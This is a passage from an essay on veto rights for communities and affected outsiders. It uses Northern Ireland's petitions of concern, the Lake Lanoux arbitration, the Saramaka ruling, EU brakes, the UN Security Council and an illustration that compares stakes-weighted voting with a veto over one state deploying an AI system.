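That makes 38 petitions of one kind and 37 of the other. The breakdown leaves out 84 petitions, so it doesn't show that half of all petitions were abuses. The total also includes repeated petitions on the same bill, four that the Speaker's Office rejected and three with too few signatures.

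Some examples of misuse are still fairly clear. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which opposes changes to abortion law, tabled both abortion petitions. Its former leader Arlene Foster said Irish nationalists had emailed her to say they would vote for the DUP because of this policy. If people on both sides hold the same view, it is hard to call it a vital interest of unionists.

A cut in welfare benefits would hurt poor unionists and poor nationalists alike, so it doesn't look like a threat to one community in particular. But it could threaten some people's subsistence, unlike a decision about flags. Several of these subjects would therefore count differently under a veto meant to protect survival, subsistence and bodily security than under one meant to protect communities. The first kind of veto would also need different holders, because people who depend on benefits don't have a party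 or bloc of their own.

In 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only in the most exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. Each petition had to state its grounds and would trigger a 14-day period of consideration, which could include reports on whether the proposal met equality and human rights standards. The UK Parliament put reforms into law in 2022. Nobody tabled a petition in the first two years after the agreement, but in February 2022 the DUP brought down the regional government in protest at post-Brexit trade rules. Power-sharing did not resume until early 2024.

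Unionist members have used the petition at least three times since then, beginning in December 2025 with a motion on Europe. The motion supported observer status in the European Parliament for Northern Ireland's politicians and asked the Assembly to say so in a letter. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026), 32 members confirmed their petition after the 14 days had passed. In January, members voted 50 to 33 for the motion, or 60.2 percent in favour, but it failed because no unionist supported it. All 16 members who belonged to neither bloc voted for it, but their votes counted towards the overall total and couldn't make up for the lack of unionist support.

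The vote also exposed a gap in the reforms. In *O'Toole* (2026), a press statement from the SDLP, a nationalist opposition party, Matthew O'Toole complained that the 2022 law was meant to keep petitions away from motions with no legal effect, but the Assembly had never adopted the rules needed to apply it. The Committee on Procedures published draft rules in November 2026. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*, a special committee could examine a petition during the 14 days, and members could no longer use several petitions in a row to prolong a delay. But the paragraph about a statement of grounds is optional, and it would allow such a statement but not require one. The draft rules need cross-community support, so the blocs that use the veto can block limits on it.

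The next dispute after the June 2026 petition on criminal responsibility began outside the Assembly that autumn, when protesters in Portadown stopped the Orange Order, a Protestant and unionist organisation, from marching along a mainly nationalist road. The DUP blamed the nationalist party Sinn Féin, among others. Love Ballymena's *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont* (2026) reported that the DUP's response would include "the targeted deploying of the Petition of Concern against elements of Sinn Fein business".

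Two weeks later, Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) noted a DUP petition against a Sinn Féin bill on schools that teach in Irish. The bill would have made the education department plan for enough teachers and classroom assistants. Irish Republican News, a strongly partisan outlet, reported in *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026) that unionist votes defeated the bill later that month.

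The education minister, the DUP's Paul Givan, defended the petition by saying that he was already doing the work the bill required, according to *Projektligji për shkollat në gjuhën irlandeze pritet të bjerë në Stormont*, an Albanian-language summary of a BBC report. If he was right, the bill was unnecessary, but that doesn't mean it threatened unionists. Before this petition, the DUP had also announced that it was using petitions because of a quarrel about a road. The 14-day pause couldn't prevent such petitions, because nobody could reject one for giving a bad reason or no reason.

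### Reasons that others can share

The argument of *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, which appeared in June 2025, is that somebody should have this power. It treats a vital interest as necessary for a veto but not sufficient:

1. A community may use a veto only to protect an interest that is vital to it, and the community itself judges how important the interest is.
2. A veto blocks a decision for the whole society, so it affects other people's interests too.
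3. Democracy requires equal concern for everyone's interests.
4. Therefore, the community must also justify its veto with reasons that anyone committed to fairness should accept.

If the community can't do this, the proposal goes to an ordinary majority vote. The test is what others *should* accept, so opponents can't defeat a veto merely by refusing to be persuaded.

The argument borrows from John Rawls's idea of public reason. Rawls thought citizens should settle basic political questions with reasons they can share as free and equal people, rather than reasons that depend on one religion or view of life. By this test, a community could not justify a veto by saying that its scripture forbids a bill, but it might by saying that the bill would close the only schools teaching in its language. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, among others, think people may accept the same law for different private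 reasons. *Veto Rights* rejects that approach for divided societies, where clashing private doctrines are often part of the conflict.

"Reasons others can share" is too vague to apply by itself, so the article uses human rights law as an illustration. Many states have accepted the same treaties, and a community can't rewrite them to suit itself.

Suppose a bill would transfer the job of allocating social housing from the legislature to local councils. One community tries to veto it because councils used to discriminate against its members. The relevant right is adequate housing, under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. An official commentary on the Covenant covers matters such as security of tenure, affordability and whether a home is fit to live in, but it doesn't specify which level of government should allocate homes. The bill is therefore compatible with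 the Covenant, and the veto fails. If the councils later discriminate, that would be a violation, but nobody could have been sure of it when the community tried to veto the bill. According to the article, this isn't a weakness in the test, since even a law that is compatible with human rights can't guarantee that officials will respect them.

The version of the test based on human rights law seems too narrow because it asks only whether the bill is already a violation. A veto for vital interests is supposed to prevent grave losses, and people have to judge most of those before anyone can be sure they will happen. Suppose eight of 20 councils turned families away because of their religion the last time they allocated homes, and the bill contains no safeguard against their doing so again. Anyone who cares about fairness should accept that as a reason to hold up the bill, whatever their own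 religion. The veto would then pass the general test but fail the human rights version. A better version would also ask whether the bill creates a serious risk of a violation.

Under the human rights version, a veto succeeds only if a bill breaches human rights. This also makes the veto rather similar to a right, because a court that can strike down laws could protect the community without a veto. The advantage of the veto is that it can stop the bill before any family loses a home.

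Human rights law is a better guide to survival, subsistence and bodily security than to flags or the wording of road signs. Treaties already protect life and an adequate standard of living, so a villager who might lose her water could appeal to them without interpreting them much more broadly.

### An umpire with four questions

Some theorists would give the decision to an umpire, an independent standing body with the authority to settle disputes about vetoes. This could be a court, a commission or a panel of ordinary citizens. Their main contribution is a method, which they borrow from courts that decide cases about rights and about the powers of federal and state governments. Under this "proportionality test", the umpire asks four questions:

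1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Is there evidence that it would serve that aim?
3. Could another measure serve the aim equally well while doing less harm?
4. If not, is the aim important enough to justify the harm?

In an ordinary rights case, only the government has to justify itself. When a community uses a veto, either side may be acting out of spite, so the umpire would ask both the bill's supporters and the veto holders to justify their aims.

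In the housing dispute, the councils may say that they know local needs, and the community may say that it fears discrimination. Both aims are legitimate. The umpire then looks at whether councils allocate homes better and at how they behaved in the past. The umpire may settle the dispute by asking whether a less harmful measure would work, because councils could allocate the homes under a common points system, with a right of appeal to an outside tribunal. Canada's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Ford v Quebec*, a case about a law on French-language signs. It accepted that protecting French was a serious aim and that the law served it, but found that the law restricted other people's expression more than necessary.

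This deals with the housing case better than checking the bill against the Covenant, because past discrimination now counts as evidence and the outcome can be a safer bill. Communities would also learn from the umpire's earlier rulings which vetoes were likely to succeed, so they might settle more disputes on their own.

Weighing the aim against the harm gives the umpire wide discretion. Supporters say that the community's members should explain how much an interest matters to them, and that the umpire should hear both sides before weighing the claims. But someone still has to compare one group's fear of discrimination with another group's need for homes, and neither group can do that impartially. Fourteen days is also hardly enough time to collect evidence from 20 councils, so a halt would have to last as long as the review.

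### Does outside review defeat the purpose?

A minority wants a veto because it doesn't trust other people to judge its interests. If an outside body can overrule the veto, the minority may feel that it still depends on other people's judgment.

Bosnia's Constitutional Court shows why this objection has some force. The Court has two Serb, two Bosniak and two Croat judges, and three foreign judges appointed by the European Court of Human Rights. The Bosniak and foreign judges form a majority, so they could reject a Serb claim even if every Serb and Croat judge accepted it. Critics also complain that the Court decides for itself what counts as a vital national interest, when it should only check whether the parties followed the procedure.

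By 2024 the authorities in Republika Srpska had suspended the Court's rulings there. Serb politicians had also held up the appointment of new Serb judges and demanded that the foreign judges leave. The political scientist Allison McCulloch notes that all the Bosnian parties want to change the veto rules but can't agree how, and that Serbs regard the veto as a guarantee of their existence.

However, removing review would make the veto holder the judge of its own case. Serb parties can already veto without review through entity voting, and they have often done so to weaken the central state. Whether to keep review depends on which mistakes people would make with a reviewing body and which they would make without one.

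Suppose communities use a veto 100 times, and 40 of those uses are justified. Without review, 60 unjustified vetoes stand. A reviewing body that is right nine times out of ten would reject 54 of them, but it would also reject four of the justified ones. Review is worth having unless wrongly rejecting a veto is more than 13.5 times as bad as wrongly allowing one (54 ÷ 4). If the body is biased and rejects half of the justified vetoes, the figure falls to 2.7 (54 ÷ 20).

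Losing a village's water for good could easily be more than 13.5 times as bad as cancelling a car park. The reviewing body should therefore be more cautious about rejecting vetoes when the threatened loss is grave. If it rejected only the most obviously unfounded claims, it might stop 30 of the unjustified vetoes and just one of the justified ones. Review would then be worth having as long as the threatened loss was no more than 30 times as bad as cancelling the project.

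The dispute over judges suggests that a reviewing body also needs a rule for filling empty seats. The veto holder can win by refusing to appoint members if a veto stands whenever the body can't sit, and the other side can do the same if the veto lapses. An outside authority should be able to fill any seat that stays empty for more than, say, 60 days.

*Veto Rights* suggests that an equality or human rights commission may be a better choice than a court, partly because disputes over vetoes can damage a court's reputation and, with it, the rule of law. A commission's findings usually aren't binding. A government may find it embarrassing to ignore them, but that is weak protection against an irreversible loss, so a commission that reviews threats to vital interests should at least have the power to decide when the halt ends.

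### Foreigners without a shared legislature

All three countries give their vetoes to members of the legislature. Foreigners have no members there to sign a petition, and they may not hear about a decision until it has taken effect. A veto for foreigners would work only if the deciding state had a duty to announce its plans and they could lodge objections with an office outside that state's control.

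Northern Ireland's "Stormont Brake" comes closer to their situation. Northern Ireland has to apply some European Union rules on goods, although it no longer elects anyone to the European Parliament. Under the brake, 30 members of the Assembly can ask the UK government to stop a changed EU rule from applying there. In November 2026 the government found that a DUP request didn't meet the legal threshold, according to 4NI's *Alliance Criticises Failed DUP Stormont Brake Bid* (2026). The people objecting were outside the body that made the rule, and a third party, the UK government, checked their claim. But the government had its own interest in the outcome, because it was preparing for a summit with the EU.

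The risk of losing their own cabinet restrains Belgium's language groups. A foreign government that blocks another state's decision wouldn't face that risk, so review would have to do more to prevent misuse. The rules could also require a deposit that a government forfeits if its claim is baseless. The deposit would have to rise with national income, or only rich countries could afford to object.

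The two sides may also struggle to find shared reasons. The housing example assumes that the state has ratified the Covenant, but some states, such as the United States, have only signed it. The case for protecting someone's life or water doesn't depend on a treaty, but without one the two sides have less law in common to argue from. Foreign reviewers wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. Serb politicians, for example, object to Bosnia's foreign judges because they are foreign.

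A mistaken ruling against the use of a veto would hurt foreigners more than a community in Northern Ireland, which would still have seats, votes and a share in government. Foreigners would have no further say in the decision, which is a reason for the reviewing body to ask them for less proof.

Foreigners may also be unable to supply much proof, because the deciding state often holds the evidence. A state with decisive AI could keep its plans and safety tests secret. If it refused to show them to the reviewing body, the body should assume that the missing evidence supports the foreigners' claim.

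## Consent and blocking rights between states

In 1950 Électricité de France asked for permission to dam Lake Lanoux in the French Pyrenees. The lake's water ran down the river Carol into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. Spaniards had no vote in France, but their government claimed a right to veto the project, which is a stronger power than a vote. The dispute led to an early and influential ruling on whether a state needs its neighbour's consent to do something that might harm the neighbour's people.

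### Lake Lanoux

A French company planned to raise Lake Lanoux's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and send the water north to the Ariège river, generating electricity on the way. A tunnel would return the same amount of water from the Ariège to the Carol upstream of Spanish users. Spain argued that a border treaty of 1866 required the two governments to agree first. The Arbitral Tribunal rejected this argument in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957).

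The arbitrators reasoned that if two states couldn't agree, a consent rule would let one state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition" take away the other's right to act on its own territory. They would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence, and they found none in the treaty, in the customs of the Pyrenees or in general international law.

France still had to notify Spain of the works, and it couldn't avoid this by declaring them harmless, because the state that may suffer is the sole judge of its own interests. It also had to consider every Spanish interest at stake, even those that no legal right protected, and make a genuine effort to reconcile them with its own. The Arbitral Tribunal added that a state can be penalised for breaking off talks without good reason, delaying abnormally or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

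France had changed its plans a great deal. It first offered compensation without returning any water, then a partial return, and from 1954 a full return. It later guaranteed Spain at least 20 million cubic metres a year, and in 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain refused because it objected to any diversion. But in July 1958, eight months after losing the case, it signed the *Agreement relating to Lake Lanoux* (United Nations, 1971). Spain therefore won real protection for its farmers without having a veto. It was also a neighbour that France had reason not to provoke, which isn't true of every group downstream.

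The case also shows a difficulty with suspensive vetoes. In 1949 the two sides agreed to leave the lake alone until they jointly decided otherwise, and Spain relied heavily on this promise. The arbitrators held that the promise lapsed when the joint commission of engineers it was meant to support failed. A promise to wait until talks succeed would give the other side a permanent veto, so few states would make one. A halt that ends when a reviewing body rules avoids this problem, because neither side can prolong it by refusing to agree.

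The ruling doesn't settle what happens when people stand to lose a vital interest. The arbitrators found that no Spanish user would go short of water, so they did not need to decide whether international law forbids a state from altering a river in a way that seriously harms people downstream.

The arbitrators considered Spain's fear that France would gain the physical power to cut off the water. They found no rule against a state gaining the power to seriously injure its neighbour, even if using that power would break its promises. States had always acquired dangerous means of action without asking the countries they might threaten, and the arbitrators refused to presume bad faith. They also noted that cutting off the Carol would dry out French fields and expose France to "formidable reprisals". A state with decisive AI would have much less to fear from reprisals, so this reassurance would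 not apply to it.

### Notice, delay and vital human needs

The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997) turned much of this approach into general rules for rivers and lakes that cross borders. A state whose plans may have a significant adverse effect on another must notify it and give it six months to reply. The other state can have six more months if the plans are unusually hard to assess. The first state may not begin work during this period without the other's consent. If the two disagree, they must negotiate, and the objecting state can ask for a further six-month pause.

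Together, these periods amount to a suspensive veto of up to 18 months. After that, the planning state may go ahead, but it remains responsible if it breaks its duties to share the river fairly and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. It can start immediately if the work is urgently needed to protect public health or safety.

Article 10 is the closest the Convention comes to a vital-interests threshold. When uses of a river conflict, states must resolve the conflict with "special regard being given to the requirements of vital human needs". In an explanation of this phrase, reproduced by the environmental law research centre IELRC, the negotiating states agreed to pay special attention to providing enough water to sustain human life. If an upstream cotton farm and a downstream town both want the last of a river's summer flow, the town's drinking water should therefore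 count for more. But the article doesn't give the town the power to stop the farm, and it offers little guidance when people on both sides of the border need the water to drink.

Even these limited duties met resistance. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention in 1997 by 103 votes to 3, with 27 abstentions, and it did not come into force until 2014. Burundi, China and Turkey voted against it. China and Turkey control the headwaters of rivers on which several other countries depend, and neither is bound by the Convention's timetable unless it joins.

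A right to notice may also give a state little protection once its neighbour has ignored it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing their joint commission, as a treaty required. The court did not find that the mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully. It decided that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open. If the pollution had been deadly, Argentina would have needed the warning before construction began.

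### Saramaka v. Suriname

The Saramaka, now usually spelled Saamaka, descend from Africans who escaped slavery on Dutch plantations and settled deep in the forest of what is now Suriname. About 60,000 of Suriname's roughly 650,000 people are Saamaka, according to KSAT's *Suriname's Saamaka tribe turns to mapping and documenting* (2026). They can vote, but other voters greatly outnumber them.

Suriname's law treated all natural resources as state property. From 1997 to 2004, the government allowed logging under at least four concessions and mining under several others on land the Saramaka had used for centuries. A government official later testified that it had been "not necessary" to consult them about the logging.

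In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the Saramaka had a collective property right in this land. The state could still restrict that right for a legitimate purpose if the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate and did not deny the Saramaka's survival as a tribal people. The Court therefore required the state to consult them about any logging or mining plan, give them a reasonable share of the benefits and have independent experts assess the likely damage before issuing a concession.

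The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state must also obtain the Saramaka's consent for "large-scale development or investment projects that would have a major impact" on their territory. In a later ruling, the court confirmed that whether the state needs consent depends on a project's level of impact.

This trigger is wider in one respect than a threshold based on survival, subsistence and bodily security, because "survival as a tribal people" includes keeping a way of life, with its own customs and economy. It could therefore protect the speakers of a dying language better than a narrow list of vital interests would. But it may be narrower in another, because the Court referred to projects that profoundly affect property rights over "a large part" of the territory. A small gold mine might poison the only stream that one village drinks from while affecting far less of the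 territory than that. The village would have a right to be consulted, and the state would have to assess the damage, but it is less clear that the mine would need the villagers' consent.

The Saramaka's right to consent depends on the land being theirs, as well as on the harm. People downstream, outside the territory, would have no such right even if they lost their water to the same mine. The judgment therefore supports a veto for threatened foreigners only indirectly, by showing that a court can make the right to consent depend on how serious a project's effects would be.

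The Inter-American Court of Human Rights heard how the Saramaka divide decisions among their clans. Each clan controls its own land, and the other clans stay out of its affairs unless a decision affects all Saramaka. If a clan tried to sell its land, the others could stop the sale. This arrangement is fairly close to an all-affected principle with a significance threshold and a veto, though it works among people who share a territory and accept the same customary law.

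### Is free, prior and informed consent a veto?

Consent is free if nobody has put pressure on the people giving it, prior if they give it before the project begins, and informed if they know the risks. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 143 votes to 4, made the phrase "free, prior and informed consent" prominent. Its Article 32 requires states to consult indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent to projects affecting their land. Lawyers and governments have argued ever since about whether states must obtain that consent or only try to.

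Those who deny that this is a veto point out that the Declaration words some other rules more strictly than its rule on projects. It flatly forbids states to relocate indigenous peoples, or store hazardous materials on their land, without their consent. Suriname voted for the Declaration, and its representative said the level of consultation depended on the circumstances. Canada, which first opposed the Declaration but later passed a law to implement it, has also denied that it creates a veto.

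Supporters of a veto reply that asking for consent makes no sense if a refusal changes nothing. A mining company that has already bought its machinery has little reason to offer a village good terms when both sides know the project will go ahead anyway. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, took a middle position in 2009. He denied that the Declaration gives a general power of veto, but thought that a significant, direct impact on people's lives or land creates a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent, and that this presumption could in some cases become a prohibition.

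Part of the disagreement is about what "veto" means. Governments tend to use the word for a refusal that needs no reasons, which is what the Lake Lanoux arbitrators objected to. A possible rule between that and mere consultation would let a refusal stop a project unless the government convinced an independent body that refusing was unreasonable or that abandoning the project would cause an even graver loss to others. This suspensive veto with review would fit Anaya's presumption well.

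The Saramaka judgment seems to go further for the largest projects, because the Court required consent and described no procedure for overriding a refusal. Governments can still reply that property rights aren't absolute, as the Court accepted. They can more easily avoid the requirement by denying that a project is large enough. An independent body therefore needs to decide which projects require consent, even if nobody may review the community's answer.

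### Vital interests in the European Union

Spain and the Saramaka tried to influence decisions that someone else had the authority to make. A state that belongs to a shared body is in a better position, because it helps write the rules and can threaten to stop taking part.

In 1965 France stopped attending meetings of the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, for about seven months. The Council was where the six member governments made decisions, and the Community's treaty provided for more majority voting from January 1966. President Charles de Gaulle opposed this change and was also in a dispute with the other members over paying for the common farm policy. The six ended the crisis in January 1966 with a statement known as the Luxembourg Compromise. Under it, when "very important interests" of a member were at stake, the others would try to find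 a solution that everyone could accept. France added that the discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the statement recorded the disagreement.

The statement had no force as a treaty, but for many years governments avoided outvoting a member that invoked such an interest. The limits of this practice became clear in 1982, when Britain tried to block an increase in farm prices, mainly to get a better deal on its payments into the Community budget. Enough other members voted anyway to pass the increase. Britain's partners, not a court, reviewed its claim, and they refused to let it use a veto on one subject to win a concession on another.

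Later treaties gave members more precise ways to object. Three of them work rather differently from a plain veto.

| EU rule | What a state must claim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy brake | "Vital and stated reasons of national policy" | No majority vote takes place; the Council may send the matter to the national leaders, who must be unanimous |
| Social security brake | A draft law would affect important aspects of its social security system | The law stops while the leaders discuss it; it fails unless they send it back within four months |
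| Criminal justice brake | A draft law would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system | The law stops for up to four months; if there is no agreement, at least nine states can adopt it among themselves |

In each case the state has to give a reason for objecting, but no court or commission checks it before the brake takes effect. The criminal justice brake is the least obstructive because the objecting state can stay out while the others go ahead. Opting out protects a state when the harm comes from having to obey the law, but it wouldn't help a country harmed by its neighbours' pollution, which would cross the border anyway.

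The EU still requires unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, for taxation and for admitting new members, so any government can block these decisions without citing a vital interest. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for majority voting in some areas, including foreign policy. Much of the frustration with the unanimity rule was over Hungary, which had repeatedly held up decisions on Ukraine and on sanctions against Russia.

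The other governments have also looked for ways around the veto. EU sanctions had frozen Russian central bank assets for six months at a time, so any member could threaten to block the next renewal. In December 2025 the governments used emergency economic powers, which require only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen indefinitely. Hungary and Slovakia opposed this. In February 2026 Hungary said it would hold up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine until Russian oil flowed again through a pipeline across Ukrainian territory. Hungary had an interest in the oil, but the loan had not caused the stoppage, much as farm prices had not been Britain's real complaint in 1982.

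Defenders of unanimity argue that a small country should not have to accept a foreign policy it thinks dangerous because larger ones have outvoted it. That is a good argument for protecting vital interests, but not for a veto over every decision. If the EU moved to majority voting, the foreign policy brake would give a small country much of this protection, and the country would at least have to state its reasons. But the move requires a unanimous decision, so the governments that benefit most from the veto can keep it.

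### The Security Council and the Baruch Plan

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have a veto, regardless of how much they have at stake. Under the UN Charter, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Smaller countries objected to the veto at the founding conference in 1945, but gave way when the great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without it.

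The Charter also lets a UN member that isn't on the Security Council join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that member's interests "specially affected". This right is much weaker than a veto. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine could speak to the Council about the attack on its people and its existence as a state. Russia vetoed the resolution deploring the invasion, although 11 of the 15 members had voted in favour.

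Two months later the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The permanent member that cast the veto can use the debate to explain its decision but doesn't have to, and the Assembly can't overturn the veto. Abolishing the veto would require changing the Charter, which needs the agreement of all five permanent members.

The United States proposed a narrower exception in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, inspect other facilities and license peaceful uses. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member could veto to protect itself or an ally. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the control system was working.

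The argument for removing the veto was that a state planning to build bombs in secret would have little to fear from inspectors if it could veto the response. But the Soviet Union was being asked to accept inspections and give up its veto on punishment while the United States still had its bombs. It would also be subject to the votes of a Council in which most members were more closely aligned with the United States. The Soviet government proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up the veto.

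In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet cooperation and never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Agreement might have failed even without Baruch's demand to remove the veto. Dean Acheson, an American official who had led work on an earlier version of the plan, thought the language about guaranteed punishment added nothing useful and made Soviet acceptance less likely. Punishing a great power for building atomic weapons could mean war, whatever the voting rules were. Whether the other powers fought would depend on their willingness to go to war, not on whether the Soviet Union had a veto.

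### Who gets a veto?

These cases suggest that affected outsiders usually get notice and consultation. Spain had both, and the Watercourses Convention adds a limited delay. Ukraine could address the Security Council but not vote in it. The Saramaka were citizens of Suriname, but they too have only a right to consultation on most projects. Their right to refuse the largest ones is the clearest exception, and it rests partly on their ownership of the land.

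A second generalisation is that absolute vetoes go mainly to states whose cooperation is indispensable. The Baruch Plan supports this, since no system of atomic control could work without the Soviet Union. The Security Council is weaker evidence. In 1945 France was recovering from occupation and Japan still held much of China, but the other Allies gave France and China vetoes, partly because of the role they hoped both would play after the war. The membership rules have also outlasted the balance of power that produced them, so India has no veto although it has far more people than France and Britain together.

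Lasting vetoes generally go to states whose agreement others need when they write or change the rules. In the European Union, Malta, with about half a million people, can veto most foreign policy decisions just as Germany can, although the EU could carry out most of its foreign policy without Malta's help. Every member could have refused to sign the treaty. Once a state has such a veto, it can keep it even after the state becomes less important.

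People with vital interests at stake often lack a veto because they have no bargaining power. A foreign dam could destroy a village that has nothing the foreign government needs. That danger is a moral reason to give the village a veto, but it does not help the village bargain for one. A few dozen villages might get a veto if their own government could refuse something else the builder wanted, such as access to a port, but their protection would depend on the builder still wanting that access.

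### Consent after the Saramaka ruling

The Saramaka got a right to refuse without that kind of bargaining power, so what Suriname did next is a useful test of consent rules based on grave harm.

By November 2011, Suriname's government had translated and published the required parts of the Saramaka judgment, paid for two radio broadcasts about it and reimbursed the Saramaka's legal costs. It had also partly complied with the order to finance a community development fund. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the government had not carried out most of the orders, although the deadlines had passed. The Saramaka's representatives wanted the Court to ask the Inter-American Development Bank to ensure that Suriname complied, but the judges said they had no power to do this and called a hearing instead. The Court's *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam* (2018) shows that it was still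 supervising the case almost 11 years after the judgment.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' most important order required Suriname to mark out the Saramaka's territory and give them collective title to it. The Court reminded Suriname that, until it did so, it must not let anyone affect the value or use of the land without the Saramaka's consent. This temporary rule covers much more than the largest projects, so by failing to grant title, Suriname has left the Saramaka with a broader veto on paper than they would have had if it had complied.

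The Saramaka have benefited little from the consent rule. The campaign group Both ENDS reported in *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* that the state was not applying the rule and that nobody was carrying out the required impact assessments. A bill on the collective rights of indigenous and tribal peoples reached the national assembly in 2021. Pinas (2024) found in *Fifty Years On, A Fight for Land Rights in Suriname Continues* that it was still unclear when the assembly would pass the bill.

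Associated Press journalists who flew over the territory saw new logging and gold mining, according to their report, which KSAT carried in October 2026. Much of it was illegal, and the Saamaka authorities had approved none of it. A road that began expanding in 2022 despite Saamaka opposition now runs about 253 kilometres, according to the community's mapping. The damage was far less extensive than in Colombia, Peru or Brazil. An adviser to Suriname's president said the government had stopped granting new gold concessions, was updating its laws and would hold talks with Saamaka leaders that month. Hugo Jabini, a Saamaka leader, said he knew of no plans for talks.

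Suriname's record in a similar case is also discouraging. In 2016, the same court published a judgment finding that the state had violated the land rights of two indigenous peoples, the Kaliña and the Lokono. The Rio Times' *Suriname Indigenous Leaders Threaten Protest* (2026) reported that indigenous leaders still wanted the government to carry out that ruling and were threatening to protest in the capital.

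Suriname never put the consent rule into practice, so its case doesn't show that such rules can't work. Nor does it support the usual worry that communities will block too much. The orders Suriname fully carried out cost some money but gave nobody power over land. Some of the logging and mining is also illegal under Suriname's own law, so enforcing ordinary rules better would help even if nobody agreed on what consent means.

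Enforcement would also leave open some questions about who speaks for the Saamaka. Some earn a living from gold and may want more mining, while others are trying to keep mining out of protected forest. The Court left them to decide by their own customs, which is reasonable for land they own together. It would still have to be clear which leaders could give consent, and whether a village whose water was in danger could refuse on its own.

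The ruling has given the Saamaka a legal claim they can use in complaints and negotiations, and they are now collecting satellite images and GPS records to support it. The claim would have more effect if the government or the companies stood to lose something by ignoring it. Other countries could, for example, refuse to buy timber or gold from concessions granted without the required consent. The pressure on Suriname would depend on how much it needed foreign buyers, and a state that didn't need them could ignore it.

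## A veto and stakes-weighted voting compared on one case

Neither the Spanish farmers nor the Saamaka had votes weighted by their stakes, so their disputes can't show whether such votes would have served them better than a veto. An invented case can at least show what each rule would decide, assuming everyone obeys the result.

### Turning stakes into votes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, give a formula for stakes-weighted voting between any two options, *x* and *y*. If *I*(*x*) measures how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, the weight of her vote is

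|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

which is the size of the difference between the two options for her. The function *f* sets how much priority the worse-off get. If *f*(*I*) = *I*, the weights are linear, and a loss of ten points counts the same for everyone. If *f* is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, a loss counts for more when the person losing has little. With square-root weights, for example, a fall from 90 to 80 has a weight of 0.54, and a fall from 20 to 10 has a weight of 1.31.

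Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes for the option that serves her own interests better, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger sum of *f*(*I*). Each voter's weight is the amount she stands to gain or lose in *f*(*I*), so the supporters of *x* outweigh its opponents exactly when choosing *x* produces more total gain than loss. Because the vote ranks options by their totals, it can't cycle, with *x* beating *y*, *y* beating *z* and *z* beating *x*.

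Angell and Huseby would weight each person's vote only by how much the decision affects her. This depends on how many of her interests it affects, how important they are to her, and how far it helps or damages them. The weight of her vote is her share of the total effect on everyone. It does not depend on how well off she is by the standards of social justice or on her power over other decisions.

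The example has three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, so each person gets her way on the matter she cares about most.

The simplest version of this rule gives linear weights on a single scale of interests. Angell and Huseby also think that extra autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, which would bring their rule closer to a concave one.

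### State A's AI system

Suppose State A is deciding whether to deploy an AI system that would make its own industries more productive but wipe out the trade on which country B lives. People's interests run from 0 to 100, and anyone below 30 has lost a vital interest, such as subsistence. Deployment would have three effects:

- The 300 million citizens of A would rise from 80 to 82.
- Five billion people elsewhere would rise from 60 to 60.1, because some goods would get cheaper.
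- The 20 million people of B would fall from 50 to 10.

Nobody else gains or loses anything, so nobody else has a vote. If each person with a stake had one vote, B would lose by 5.3 billion to 20 million.

Under linear weights, each person in B has a vote worth 40, which is 20 times the vote of a citizen of A and 400 times the vote of someone elsewhere. But the majority of points still favours deploying the system. In millions of points, A's citizens have 300 × 2 = 600 and the people elsewhere have 5,000 × 0.1 = 500, for a total of 1,100 in favour. B has 20 × 40 = 800 against. Even if everyone in B fell to 0, there would be only 1,000 against, and A would still deploy the system.

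B therefore has 42 percent of the total weight but no effect on the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that a voter can have weight without influence. In their example, a voter with one vote faces three others with two votes each and can never change the outcome.

With square-root weights, the system loses by 78.2 to 65.6, because a vote in B is now worth 3.91, compared with 0.111 in A and 0.0065 elsewhere. A veto for B also blocks the system, because B's people would fall below 30.

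B's protection under a weighted vote thus depends on giving priority to the worse-off. Angell and Huseby's ban on sacrificing vital interests would protect B too, but that ban doesn't follow from linear weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can accept a veto more easily, although their theorem covers only votes. They count a veto right as a form of power, and they care less about exact proportions than about giving more power to people with higher stakes.

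### Who chooses the function?

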